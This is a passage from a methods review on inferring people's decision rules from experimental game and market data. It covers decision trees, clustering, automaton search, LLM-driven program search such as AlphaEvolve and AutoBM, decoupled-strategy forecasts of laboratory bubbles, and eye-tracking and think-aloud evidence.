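Romero and Rosokha's test of Breitmoser's rules showed that estimates based on a list can mislead when people follow rules that are not on it. An analyst can avoid this problem by having a computer construct rules from people's choices. The analyst still decides what information a rule can use and what form it can take, but some methods restrict the rules less than others.

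### Which past events matter

*Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Engle-Warnick, 2007) tested which past events predicted people's choices, without fitting complete strategies. Each of the 214 participants played 20 supergames of one of five games, and each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. For every choice, the analysis considered the person's own last choice, the opponent's last choice, and whether the opponent had cooperated or defected at any earlier point in the supergame. A response to the opponent's last choice is a sign of Tit-for-Tat, while a response to any earlier defection is a sign of Grim. Signs of Tit-for-Tat appeared in every game except the one in which the two players' payoffs always added up to the same amount. Signs of Grim appeared only in a trust game and a coordination game.

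These are average responses, so a group in which some people play Tit-for-Tat and others play Grim could show signs of both. In the one game of the five that had the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, a person's own last choice was the only predictor of their next choice that held in all four sessions. That could be habit, but Grim players also keep defecting once they have begun to punish.

A classification-tree algorithm chooses which events matter and how to combine them. It tries every yes-or-no question on a given list, such as "Did the other player defect in the last round?", and keeps the one that best separates cooperative choices from defections. It then repeats the search within each resulting group. Engle-Warnick used trees to model play in an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it.

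A decision tree is easy to read as a rule, but the algorithm that builds it can miss rules that depend on two events together. A player using Win-Stay-Lose-Shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they made different ones. If all four outcomes are equally common, this player cooperates half the time after either move by the other player, and half the time after either of their own moves. Neither player's last move predicts the next choice by itself, so an algorithm that stops when no single question helps would treat the player as choosing at random.

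Symbolic regression can express a wider range of rules because the computer searches for a formula. Duffy and Engle-Warnick applied it to experimental data in 2002 using genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, keeps those that predict best, and creates new ones by swapping parts between them and making random changes. Nay and Gilligan (2015), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, object that this freedom makes it easier to fit chance patterns, and that researchers must adapt the method to each problem so that the random changes still produce meaningful rules.

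### Grouping people by what they did

An analyst can also group people by similar behavior and then work out each group's rule. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues did this in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (2022), with 188 people who played 100 rounds, 92 with the same partner throughout and 96 with a new partner every round.

Researchers first grouped people by how often they had experienced each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They used k-means clustering, which treats each person as a point and looks for a given number of centers close to the points around them. They then divided each group by how often its members cooperated after each outcome, and fitted a hidden Markov model to each subgroup. Among people with fixed partners, 30 had mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mutual defection, and 32 a mixture. The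 second step divided these three groups into eight subgroups, and produced eleven subgroups among people whose partners changed.

The first step groups people by outcomes, which depend partly on the partner. A Tit-for-Tat player would be placed in the cooperative group when paired with a cooperator and in the defecting group when paired with someone who always defects. Montero-Porras and colleagues interpret the split among people with fixed partners as self-selection, and note that both partners in a pair always fell into the same one of the three groups. But fixed partners must have the same number of rounds of mutual cooperation and of mutual defection, so the method would tend to group them together whatever rules they followed.

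The probabilities in the hidden Markov models combine how often a situation arose with how people responded to it, so finding the rule requires comparing them. In one cooperative subgroup, the model for the first 25 rounds gives a probability of 29% to cooperating after being exploited and 12.5% to defecting. Cooperation accounts for 29 of those 41.5 percentage points, which implies that these people forgave a defection about 70% of the time.

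After 25 rounds, both subgroups of the cooperative group had settled into mutual cooperation. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture learning. Playing more rounds would not fully solve this problem, because in the cooperative group the early rounds provide the most evidence about the rule people use, and people may still be changing their rule then.

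### Searching for an automaton

Nay and Gilligan used a computer to search for the finite automaton that best predicted people's choices in five sets of prisoner's dilemma experiments, including those of Dal Bó and Fréchette and of Fudenberg and colleagues. The automaton could change state depending on both players' last choices. The search used 108,305 of the 135,388 choices, and the researchers used the other 27,083 only to test the result.

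They used a genetic algorithm, which works like genetic programming but on a fixed format, in this case a string of binary digits for each automaton. The algorithm started with 175 random strings and scored each by the share of choices it predicted correctly. It then built each new generation by combining parts of high-scoring strings and occasionally changing digits at random, while keeping the best 5% unchanged. A two-state automaton takes only ten digits, so the computer could have tried all 1,024 possibilities. There are 4.3 million possibilities with three states and about 69 billion with four.

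| Rule | Correct predictions on the holdout data |
|---|---|
| Best two-state automaton ("noisy grim") | 82% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 77% |
| Grim | 72% |
| 16 other strategies from Fudenberg and colleagues | 46–77% |
| Random guessing | 50% |

The winning automaton, noisy grim, cooperates in the first round, and after that only if both players cooperated in the previous round. A player who follows Grim without mistakes makes the same choices. The two rules make different predictions only when both players have returned to cooperation after an earlier defection. In those rounds, noisy grim predicts cooperation and Grim predicts defection. The ten-point gap between them therefore comes entirely from such rounds, which must make up at least 10% of the holdout decisions. People evidently return to cooperation much more often than Grim predicts.

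Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, even for predictors that involve no strategy. If the 16 other strategies included Always Cooperate and Always Defect, predicting the same choice every time would score at most 54%, because neither strategy scored below 46% and their scores add up to 100%. Predicting that people will repeat their own last choice is a harder standard to beat. It differs from noisy grim only when the person cooperated and the partner defected. In the 12 experiments that Backhaus and Breitmoser pooled, people cooperated again in 33% of such cases, so repetition would be right in a third of them and noisy grim in two thirds. If such cases make up 10% to 20% of decisions, repetition would score about 75% to 79% overall, roughly the same as Tit-for-Tat.

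The automaton also describes a group average. In the pooled experiments, mutual cooperation was the only outcome after which people usually cooperated, so predicting the more common choice in each situation gives the noisy grim rule. A group of Semi-Grim players would produce the same automaton, and so would the earlier group of ten people, only four of whom played Grim. The search therefore cannot show how many people follow the rule it finds.

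Nay and Gilligan tested their method on simulated players who used Tit-for-Tat or Grim but sometimes made the opposite choice from the one their rule called for. The search recovered the player's automaton every time when both players departed from their rules in 2.5% to 32.5% of rounds. When neither player departed from their rule, most of the recovered automata contained errors, because the players quickly settled into repeating the same moves. These tests are evidence that the search can recover one player's rule from 4,000 rounds, but they do not cover data that combine hundreds of people with different rules.

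### Programs written by a language model

An automaton limited to the last round's choices cannot express a rule such as "favor moves that have paid well recently". A computer program can, but random changes to a program usually break it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a method in which a language model writes the changes and a separate evaluator scores the results. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch to find programs that predict the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies in a learning task with rewards. The programs predicted each species' choices better than the best existing models.

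Wang and colleagues applied a successor, AlphaEvolve, to the rock, paper, scissors games that Brockbank and Vul's participants played against bots. After each round, a candidate program receives both players' moves and the points the person earned, updates an internal record, and outputs a probability for each of the person's three possible next moves. The program can contain up to ten adjustable numbers, such as how quickly old rounds lose influence.

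The search starts with a program that gives every move a probability of one third. At each step, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash receives one program to improve, several earlier programs, and their scores, and proposes changes to the code. The computer then fits the new program's adjustable numbers to the data and scores the program. Programs that score well become the basis for further changes.

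Each program gets two scores. The first is its cross-validated likelihood, which measures how much probability the program gives to the moves people actually made. The computer fits the adjustable numbers on half of the games, measures the likelihood on the other half, and then swaps the halves. The second score is Halstead effort, a measure of how hard code is to understand. It depends on the number of operators in the code, such as plus signs, and of operands, such as variables:

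```
effort = (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2) × (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2)
```

N1 and N2 are the total numbers of operators and operands, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. Without this second score, the search could keep adding code for tiny gains in prediction.

Wang and colleagues used half of the games for the search and the other half to compare the best AlphaEvolve program with three alternatives. The first was the equilibrium, which gives every move a probability of one third. The second was a learning model from behavioral game theory, which gradually favors moves that have worked well and also predicts what the opponent will learn. The third was a recurrent neural network, which can fit very complex patterns but is hard to interpret. On the human games, the program, the learning model and the neural network all predicted much better than the equilibrium. The program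 was significantly better than the learning model and about as good as the neural network.

The learning model may have done worse partly because it learns separately for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, and a 300-round game provides fewer than four rounds per history on average. The program's match with the neural network is more informative, since it suggests that the program missed few regularities that a much more flexible model could detect. Wang and colleagues ran each method three times and reported the run that did best on the comparison games. This slightly inflates the scores, but they applied the same procedure to the program and the network.

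### The simplest good program for people

Many programs predicted almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues took the simplest one whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. For the human games, that program works as follows:

- It keeps a table of how well each move has paid, depending on the person's own previous move and the opponent's recent moves.
- After each round, it compares the outcome with the value in the table and adjusts the value. Good and bad surprises can have different effects, and old values fade.
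- It keeps a running record of how often the opponent has played each move, with more weight on recent rounds.
- It gives the highest probability to the move with the highest value, after a bonus for one of the person's own earlier moves.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people combine learning from payoffs with a simple model of the opponent that counts how often each move occurs. The programs for Google's and OpenAI's more capable language models also record which moves the opponent tends to make after which others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this richer record is why those models won more often than people did.

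The same code in the human program can describe different kinds of memory, depending on its fitted numbers. If the newest round has nearly all the weight, the record of the opponent's moves is effectively just the last move, whereas if the newest round has little weight, the record is a long-run count.

The names in the code can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues describe the bonus as a bias towards repeating the last move, but their published code gives the bonus to the move before that one. Its fitted value can be negative, which means the player avoids that move.

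The program can also beat a bot without predicting the bot's next move. Against the bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, a player who wins with paper will keep winning by playing scissors next and then rock. The program can learn this from its table, because scissors tends to win after the player's own paper. It can therefore reproduce the success of a player who cycles one step ahead of the bot, so its good predictions do not show that people were modeling the opponent.

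The program also describes an average player. Most participants played only one game, so Wang and colleagues fitted one set of numbers to everyone. If some people learn quickly and others keep repeating a favorite move, the program could fit neither group.

### Another search, another rule

*Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoBM, a method that changes a rule's description before changing any code. A language model writes each candidate rule as a list of terms and explains each term. Another model turns the list into code, and the computer fits it to the data. The first model then reviews which predictions failed and which terms helped, and uses this to write new candidates. Each search started with five candidates and produced up to 200 more.

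One of their tests used 500 games of rock, paper, scissors with 50 rounds each. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual move, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.099 | 33.3% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 1.095 | 35.9% |
| FunSearch | 1.094 | 38.6% |
| AutoBM | 1.074 | 44.3% |

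AutoBM's improvement in loss is consistent with its seemingly much larger improvement in accuracy. A model that always gave the move it rated most likely a probability of 44%, and was right 44% of the time, would have a loss of about 1.07. People's moves in these games were only slightly predictable. The FunSearch result comes from Xie, Yu and colleagues' own run with the same limit of 200 candidates, so it is little evidence of how searches with more computing power would perform.

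AutoBM's best model scores each move like this:

```
score = θ1 × (how often you have played the move, recent rounds counting more)
      − θ3 × (share of the last c rounds in which you played it)
      + θ4 × (wins with it minus ties and losses with it, over the last c rounds) / c
```

Moves with higher scores are more likely to be played. The first term represents habit, the second a reluctance to repeat a move too often, and the third a preference for moves that have recently won. The opponent's moves affect the score only through wins, whereas the program from AlphaEvolve records them directly. The two searches used different data, and Brockbank and Vul's bots rewarded people for noticing patterns, so people may have played differently in the two experiments.

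The first two terms also show why a readable formula can be hard to interpret. Both depend on how often the person has recently played the move, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. In the extreme case where both cover only the last round, the data can determine only the difference between θ1 and θ3. An analyst then couldn't tell a strong habit with a strong reluctance to repeat from a weak habit with no reluctance. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should interpret such numbers as traits of a person only if behavioral data can determine them.

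### Does a good program describe how people choose?

Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses and do not claim that people use them. Prediction alone often cannot show which of several procedures people use. In *Heuristic search of heuristics*, an evolutionary search without a language model produced many programs that explained the same reaction times and choices.

Evidence about the decision process can change which program a search selects. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, ran a similar search on choices between risky options, with and without a record of what people said while deciding. Adding the record led to a different kind of model for 69.4% of participants, mostly shifting from models that compare the options directly to models that first combine everything about an option into one overall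 value. The new models also predicted held-out choices better. This is good evidence that choices alone were not enough to identify how people decided, though several models could still fit both the choices and the words.

Researchers can rule out a program without further data if it predicts well by using information the person did not yet have, such as the outcome of the round it is predicting. Wang and colleagues prevented programs from using such information by giving them only the results of rounds already played.

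The other objection is that the language model has already learned the published theories. The AlphaEvolve prompt tells it to act as "a renowned expert in behavioral game theory" and to draw on the scientific literature. Learning from payoffs, modeling opponents and repeating one's own moves are all established ideas in that literature, so their appearance in the best programs is not an independent rediscovery. In effect, the search replaces the analyst's short list with a much longer, unwritten one. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) notes that searches with language models inherit biases from their training data, while symbolic regression relies more on the data being fitted but can express fewer rules.

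Using prior knowledge to propose rules does not make their predictions on new games less accurate, and the players' choices still determine which rules survive. The programs found for people and for the stronger language models kept different kinds of records of the opponent, and the program found for people predicted the language models' moves significantly worse than the language models' own programs did. The search was therefore not just repeating a favorite theory. However, it may never propose a rule unlike anything in the literature.

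Researchers can use simulated players to test whether a search finds the rule that produced the players' choices. In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models Using Large Language Models*, Rmus and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose cognitive models over ten rounds of feedback. They also tested whether it had already seen the data and whether it could recover known models from simulated choices. Recovering a known model is easier because the language model's training data may have included descriptions of it. A harder test would use simulated players who follow a rule that appears in no published theory, such as changing moves after every third loss.

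## Predicting market experiments from strategies that ignore the next outcome

The program searches worked on two-player games with a record of each player's moves. In a market, each trader reacts to a price that everyone's orders move at once, and there are 2⁶⁴ strategies that depend only on whether the price rose or fell in each of the last six rounds. Andersen and de Peretti forecast what the group will do by looking for moments when many strategies lead to a choice that does not depend on the next price move. They do not try to recover anyone's complete strategy.

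### A minority game for speculators

The method relies on a variant of the minority game from 2003, which Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, proposed as a better model of speculation. Traders buy or sell one share per round, and the price rises if buyers outnumber sellers and falls if sellers outnumber buyers. The minority game rewards a trader for being on the smaller side in the current round. Speculators, however, make money if the price moves their way after they have traded, so Andersen and Sornette changed the payoff:

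```
Minority game:  payoff = −a(t) × A(t)
$-game:         payoff =  a(t−1) × A(t)
```

Here a(t) is 1 if the trader buys in round t and −1 if the trader sells, and A(t) is the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. Suppose seven of eleven traders buy in one round and eight buy in the next, so A is 3 and then 5. For orders in the first of these rounds, each buyer scores −3 and each seller 3 in the minority game. In the $-game, each buyer scores 5 and each seller −5, because the price rose again after they traded.

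In the $-game, a trader can profit by following the crowd. If everyone else buys in every round, the price keeps rising and a trader who sells loses, so everyone buying forever is an equilibrium, as is everyone selling forever. In the minority game, a trend cannot last because traders profit by going against it. When Andersen and Sornette simulated the $-game, a "stubborn majority" always drove the price towards infinity or zero within tens or hundreds of rounds. The majority gained at the expense of the market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of any surplus orders. Prices looked more like those of real markets when each trader could hold only one position at a time.

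*Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models* criticizes the $-game for scoring each trade as if the trader reversed it one round later, which the simulated traders do not do. The paper accepts that people might judge their trades this way.

### Strategies with a settled answer

Suppose that a strategy depends on the last two price moves. It names a choice for each of four histories (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down, with the older move first), so there are 16 strategies. If the price has just gone up, the history after the next move will be either up-up or up-down. A strategy that gives the same answer to both has settled its choice before the next move happens. The answer to up-up can be either "buy" or "sell", the answer to up-down must match it, and the other two answers are free. That makes 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 of the 16 strategies. Four of the eight have settled on buying:

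| Strategy | After up-up | After up-down | After down-up | After down-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Sell only after two falls | Buy | Buy | Buy | Sell |
| Sell only after a fall and then a rise | Buy | Buy | Sell | Buy |
| Copy the price move before last | Buy | Buy | Sell | Sell |

These strategies are decoupled after a rise. A strategy can be decoupled after one price move and not after another. For example, "sell only after two falls" is not decoupled after a fall, because it buys if the price then rises and sells if the price falls again.

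*A Mechanism for Pockets of Predictability in Complex Adaptive Systems* (Andersen and Sornette, 2005) introduced decoupled strategies, whose answer after a given history does not depend on the next move or moves. After any history, half of all strategies are decoupled from the next move, one in eight from the next two moves, and one in 128 from the next three, so the method can only be used to predict a short way ahead.

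If six of eleven traders use strategies that have settled on buying in a given round, whatever the next price move is, the price must rise in that round regardless of what the other five do. Traders who chose strategies at random would rarely line up like this, because about as many would have settled on selling. But simulated traders in these games each hold several strategies and use the one that has earned most so far, which can push them towards similar choices. Andersen and Sornette simulated a minority game with 101 traders and a memory of three rounds. In 17.5% of rounds, enough traders had settled on the same side to determine the outcome. This never happened when the computer shuffled the strategies at random in every round.

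Nobody can see traders' strategies in a real market, so Andersen and Sornette fitted ten simulated $-games to 61 daily moves of the Nasdaq stock index and used them to forecast the next 62. The forecasts were right on 53% of all 62 days, on 67% of the 39 days with a larger surplus of settled buyers or sellers, and on 82% of the 17 days with a still larger one. An even higher threshold left only six days, and the forecasts were right on 67% of them.

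### Ten markets in Paris

Andersen and de Peretti applied the idea to ten laboratory markets, each with ten students and 60 rounds of 15 seconds. In each round, participants saw short items of real economic news and could buy or sell one share, or wait. The share started at €5, and participants learned that this was the correct price given its expected dividend of 10 cents. The researchers chose news that was neutral overall, so it did not justify a drift in the price. Participants could borrow without interest and sell shares they did not own. If all ten bought in the same round, the price rose by about 10%. At the end, those who had gained shared €200 in proportion to their gains.

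The researchers made their forecasts after the experiments, but the forecast for each round used only earlier prices:

1. The computer created ten simulated traders and gave each of them between one and ten random strategies, with a memory of one to six rounds.
2. It fed them the real price record from the experiment. Each simulated trader scored its strategies with the $-game payoff and used the best one, but its choices had no effect on the price.
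3. The computer worked out what share of the strategies in use had settled on buying, and what share on selling.
4. It repeated these steps 1,000 times with new random strategies and averaged the shares.
5. If the two averages differed by more than 0.2, it forecast a move in the direction of the larger one.

Andersen and de Peretti chose the limits on memory and on the number of strategies after interviewing participants, and larger limits gave similar results. The table shows the forecasts at the 0.2 threshold.

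| Experiment | What the price did | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear bubble | 46 | 46 (100%) |
| 2 | Bubble about a tenth as large | 27 | 19 (70%) |
| 3 | Very weak trend | 23 | 13 (57%) |
| 4 | No trend, then a weak rise and a small fall | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| 5 | No trend | 0 | – |
| 6 | No trend | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| 7 | Weak trend | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Weak trend | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | No trend | 0 | – |
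| 10 | Very weak trend | 0 | – |

The method made a forecast in 126 of the 600 rounds and was right 97 times, 46 of them in the first experiment. In the other experiments, it was right 51 times out of 80 (64%). If the rounds were independent, coin tosses would do at least that well about 1% of the time. When the second bubble is also excluded, the method was right 32 times out of 53 (60%), which coin tosses would match or beat about 8% of the time.

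Forecasts do not clearly become more accurate as the gap between settled buyers and sellers grows, as they should if settled strategies drive the price. In the second experiment, the success rate stays between 62% and 75% as the threshold for the gap rises. In the fourth, it rises from 65% to 73% and then drops to 57% for the seven rounds with the largest gaps. There are too few rounds to rule out a real relationship. The average gap never exceeded 0.36 in any experiment, far from the majority that would make a forecast certain.

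### Would a simpler rule do as well?

A coin toss is too weak a benchmark for forecasts in a market that keeps rising. The natural comparison is a rule that predicts the price will keep moving in its recent direction. If the price rose in all 46 rounds the method forecast in the first experiment, as the steady bubble suggests, forecasting a rise every time would also have been right 46 times. Andersen and de Peretti report no comparison of this kind.

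One reason to expect the two forecasts to be similar is that, during a run of rises, the $-game payoff rewards every strategy that has been buying, so simulated traders switch to strategies that buy. The gap between settled buyers and sellers therefore partly measures the trend.

Andersen and de Peretti give two reasons to think their method does more than follow a trend. First, they argue that the perfect score in the first experiment is "less trivial than it appears", because a bubble can form without a gap opening up. In earlier simulations of the $-game, only 54% to 57% of bubbles involved enough settled strategies to determine the price, so the method could have missed a bubble that a trend-following forecaster would have caught. Second, the gap was large in the first half of the fourth experiment, even though the price had no trend. This argument is better, but the 65% success rate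 covers the whole experiment, including the later rise and fall, so it does not show how well the method did in the half without a trend.

Roszczynska, Nowak and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting speculative bubbles created in experiments via decoupling in agent based models*, had groups of 11 Warsaw students play the $-game and compared two rules for detecting the start of a bubble. The simpler rule waited for a run of moves in the same direction, as long as the memory in the game (three or five rounds). It gave false alarms in all three of the markets they plotted. The other rule waited until the share of settled strategies had moved in one direction for the same number of rounds, and it gave no false alarms. But a run of three rises is common in any market, so a simple rule that waited for a longer run would have been a fairer comparison.

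It is also unclear how much the restriction to settled strategies contributes in the Paris markets. Andersen and de Peretti describe their results as forecasts of the next price move. The history that determines a simulated trader's next choice is known before that move, so the computer could count every simulated trader's choice, settled or not. In the Nasdaq test, Andersen and Sornette found that the simulated games could not forecast the index on ordinary days, which suggests that the restriction helped there. The Paris study has no such test. It would also be useful to compare the forecasts with ones based on the news, since all ten groups saw the same items. If certain items moved prices in the same direction in most groups, nine of the markets might forecast the tenth without any simulated traders.

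To check that the simulations were stable, the researchers repeated them many times for several experiments and got nearly the same gaps. This shows that 1,000 simulations are enough to average out the random strategies, but it doesn't show how the method would do with other groups of people.

No one appears to have independently replicated the ten experiments. Andersen and Nowak (2020), in *Symmetry and financial Markets*, reuse one of them as an illustration but add no new test. Results from experimental markets have often failed to replicate. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) retested 17 claims from four other studies using 166 new markets, and confirmed only 3 of the 14 results that were originally statistically significant.

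### Whose strategies are they?

The method forecasts the price, which depends only on the difference between the numbers of buyers and sellers, although Andersen and de Peretti present it as a way to reveal the heuristics people use. The simulated traders received their strategies at random, and the study does not compare these strategies with any participant's orders. Roszczynska and colleagues acknowledge that participants do not hold strategies as tables and "use 'rules of thumb'" instead. Any such rule that depends on past price moves can be written as a table, but the simulation does not show which table describes which person.

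Settled strategies also make it hard to identify a rule. After a rise, the four strategies in the table above all lead to buying two rounds later, so observed choices cannot distinguish them at the moments the method uses.

The simulated traders also face a different task from the participants. They must buy or sell in every round, while participants could wait. In the $-game, a purchase earns one round's price change, but a participant who bought early and then waited would profit from every later rise. A bubble in the $-game also enriches every trader who joins it, while the Paris participants shared a fixed €200, so a bubble could not increase the group's earnings. Participants may therefore have had reasons to buy that don't apply to the simulated traders.

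Similar prices can come from different individual behavior. *Synchronization in human decision-making* describes related markets in which groups of men and groups of women both pushed the price far from the asset's underlying value, but through different kinds of individual risk-taking.

The most direct evidence about people comes from a test in Warsaw. *Short and Long Term Investor Synchronization Caused by Decoupling* (Roszczynska-Kurasinska, Nowak and colleagues, 2012) reports it in a later account of the $-game experiments. In seven of eight groups, the price ended up rising or falling steadily. In four of these seven, after the price had moved in one direction for at least 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly reversed the sign of the price change shown to participants. People who have already settled on their next choice should ignore such a reversal. In two of these four groups, the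 simulations showed that a majority of the traders had settled (75% and 65%), and the participants carried on as before.

In the other two groups, the simulations showed few settled strategies, so Roszczynska-Kurasinska and colleagues made no forecast. The test therefore has no case in which the method correctly predicted that people would react to the false price. Someone who has seen 15 rises in a row may also treat a single fall as a blip, whatever the simulations show. Roszczynska-Kurasinska and colleagues describe settled strategies in people similarly, as a belief that the trend is established and that a reversal is temporary.

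## What participants look at, say and expect

Choices and prices rarely show what a person had in mind. Two people may make the same offer in a negotiation, one because they worked out what the other side would accept and one because the offer seemed fair. What they looked at, said or expected can help distinguish these reasons.

### Opening boxes to see the payoffs

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, had pairs of people bargain over an amount of money that shrank each time they failed to agree. Player 1 first proposed how to divide about $5.00. If player 2 refused, they proposed how to divide about $2.50. If player 1 refused that, they made a final proposal for dividing about $1.25.

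Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last stage. There, player 2 would get nothing by refusing, so player 1 can keep almost all of the $1.25. In the second stage, player 2 must therefore offer player 1 $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. Player 1 can foresee this and should offer player 2 $1.25 at the start, keeping $3.75.

The computer hid the three amounts in boxes, and a box stayed open only while the cursor was on it. The amounts varied slightly between games, so participants had to look them up each time. The last column of the table gives the figures for untrained participants from *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006).

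| Stage | Amount | When backward induction needs it | Share of looking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | Last | 60–75% |
| 2 | $2.50 | Second | 20–30% |
| 3 | $1.25 | First | 5–10% |

Someone using backward induction should open the third box first, then the second, and move mostly from later boxes to earlier ones. Untrained participants mostly moved the other way. Also, 10% never opened the third box and 19% never opened the second, so these people can't have used backward induction, whatever they offered.

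Inferring how people reason from the order in which they look requires a stronger assumption, because a person could memorise all three amounts in any order and then think. Johnson and colleagues tested this by having participants bargain with a computer that they knew would act rationally and selfishly. The researchers then taught them backward induction without telling them how to search. After the lesson, participants searched in roughly the predicted order. People who use backward induction therefore tend to look in that order, although others might do so for different reasons.

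The average offer was $2.11 to another person, $1.84 to the computer, and $1.22 to the computer after the lesson. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between $2.11 and the predicted $1.25 came from limited computation and some from fairness. *Measuring cognition in economic decisions* (Crawford, 2015) gives the two causes about equal weight. The 27-cent drop when the partner was a computer may overstate the role of fairness, because playing a computer also removed any doubt about how the other side would respond.

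Hiding the amounts in boxes could itself discourage people from thinking ahead. Crawford notes that untrained participants made decisions like those in earlier bargaining experiments, which suggests that the boxes had little effect. However, a comparison between separate experiments could miss a modest effect.

### Following people's eyes

The same technique can distinguish between rules in games where both players choose at once from a table of payoffs. In experiments by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, some participants seemed to choose the option with the highest average payoff, but picking the option with the single highest payoff would explain their choices equally well. A person who averages should compare their own payoffs in a systematic order, while someone looking for the highest number can scan in almost any order. Crawford reports that adding the search data shifted the estimates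 towards averaging. This was partly because looking for the highest number is compatible with so many search patterns that the data can hardly support it.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Crawford associates looking back and forth between both players' payoffs for the same outcome with a concern for fairness, while *Predicting choice behaviour in economic games using gaze data* associates it with trying to coordinate. Zonca et al. suggest that people who do this may instead have misunderstood the game. They also ask whether people who ignore the other player's payoffs think that player has no preferred choice, or have not realised that those payoffs matter. After applying other decision rules, the less sophisticated players looked more at others' payoffs, which suggests that some had not thought to do so before. Cooperative players did not change where they looked, so they are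 less likely to have misunderstood the game.

Eye-trackers record where people look without hiding any information on the screen. *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) used them in a game where four players each choose a number from 0 to 10 and the player closest to a target wins. The target is 2 plus two thirds of the average of the other three numbers in one version, and 10 minus two thirds of that average in the other. In both versions, everyone choosing 6 is an equilibrium.

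Suppose you expect the others to average 3. The target is then 4 in the first version and 8 in the second. If the others reason the same way and choose those numbers, the target becomes about 4.7 in both. So successive steps of reasoning stay on the same side of 6 in the first version and jump across it in the second. Participants' eyes moved between areas of the payoff table 15.1 times on average in the second version and 8.5 times in the first, although the total number of places their eyes rested hardly differed. This fits step-by-step reasoning. However, the researchers had shaded the best replies in the table, and the shaded cells lay in different areas in the two versions, so the shading may have drawn people's eyes. Funaki and colleagues acknowledge that the screen layout may explain some eye movements, and that the data don't capture reasoning from memory.

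People may also look at information without using it as a model predicts. *Studying learning in games using eye-tracking* (2009) found that participants learning a game looked at the other players' payoffs, as they would if they were trying to anticipate others' moves. Yet simple models of anticipation fitted their choices poorly. In *A Window of Cognition* (2018), Chen, Huang and Wang classified people by the number of steps of reasoning their eye movements implied. For more than half of them, this matched the classification based on their choices.

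Researchers usually have to guess which eye movements a rule should produce. Krol and Krol (2017), in *A novel approach to studying strategic decisions with eye-tracking and machine learning*, propose having participants do a variant of the task that leads them to think as a model assumes. A program then checks whether their eye movements in the original task resemble those in the variant. Johnson and colleagues' lesson in backward induction served much the same purpose.

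Most of these experiments concern a single game rather than how people respond to many rounds of history. An experimenter could adapt the method by hiding past moves in boxes. In rock, paper, scissors, a forgetful player who relies on their own last move would open a different box from one who relies on the opponent's, even when both make the same choice.

Being watched may also change how people behave. In *Strategic gaze* (Hausfeld, von Hesler and Goldlücke, 2020), people who could see where another player had looked earned substantially more, provided that the other player's gaze was not being shown live. Gaze therefore gives some information about the coming choice, so players have a reason to disguise it if they know an opponent is watching. The effect on earnings may depend on the game. In Gopnarayan (2025), 79 pairs bargained, and sellers who saw live where buyers were looking responded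 to what they saw but earned no more than other sellers. Neither comparison tests whether people choose differently when only the experimenter sees the recording.

### Listening to teams

A player's choices in the minority game may look random because the player is randomising on purpose or because the player is following a rule that nobody has identified. Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011), in *The Minority Game Unpacked*, tried to find out which by making each of the three players a team of three people. The teams discussed their strategies freely and decided by majority vote, and the researchers recorded and analysed the discussions.

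The teams' discussions gave no evidence that they were following the equilibrium in which everyone picks each side half the time. People are often bad at producing random sequences, but these teams were not trying to. According to *The Minority Game Unpacked*, models in which people repeat successful choices fitted the discussions better than models in which people form beliefs about others. Teams that did reason about others' beliefs earned more than average. The 2014 version of the paper, by Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner, adds that successful teams came to focus more on their own past successes than on what other teams did, and that more strategic teams led their competitors to become more self-centred.

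In Linde's experiment, by contrast, most submitted strategies randomised in some situations, perhaps because the entry form asked for a probability. People in a team discussion have to give a reason for picking a side, and a random choice is hard to justify. Each method may therefore push people towards the kind of rule that researchers find when they use it.

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust the reasons people give. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe how they make their choices and offer a plausible explanation instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that what people say can be good evidence if they report their thoughts as they have them, and that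 problems arise mainly when people explain themselves afterwards.

The teams spoke before each decision, so they were not explaining a choice they had already made. But someone with a hunch may still invent arguments to persuade the others. One test is whether what people say helps predict what they do, as it did in the study of risky choices by Xie, Jagadish and colleagues. Teams that reasoned about others' beliefs also earned more, which suggests that their words reflected their actual reasoning, although more capable people may simply be better at both talking and playing.

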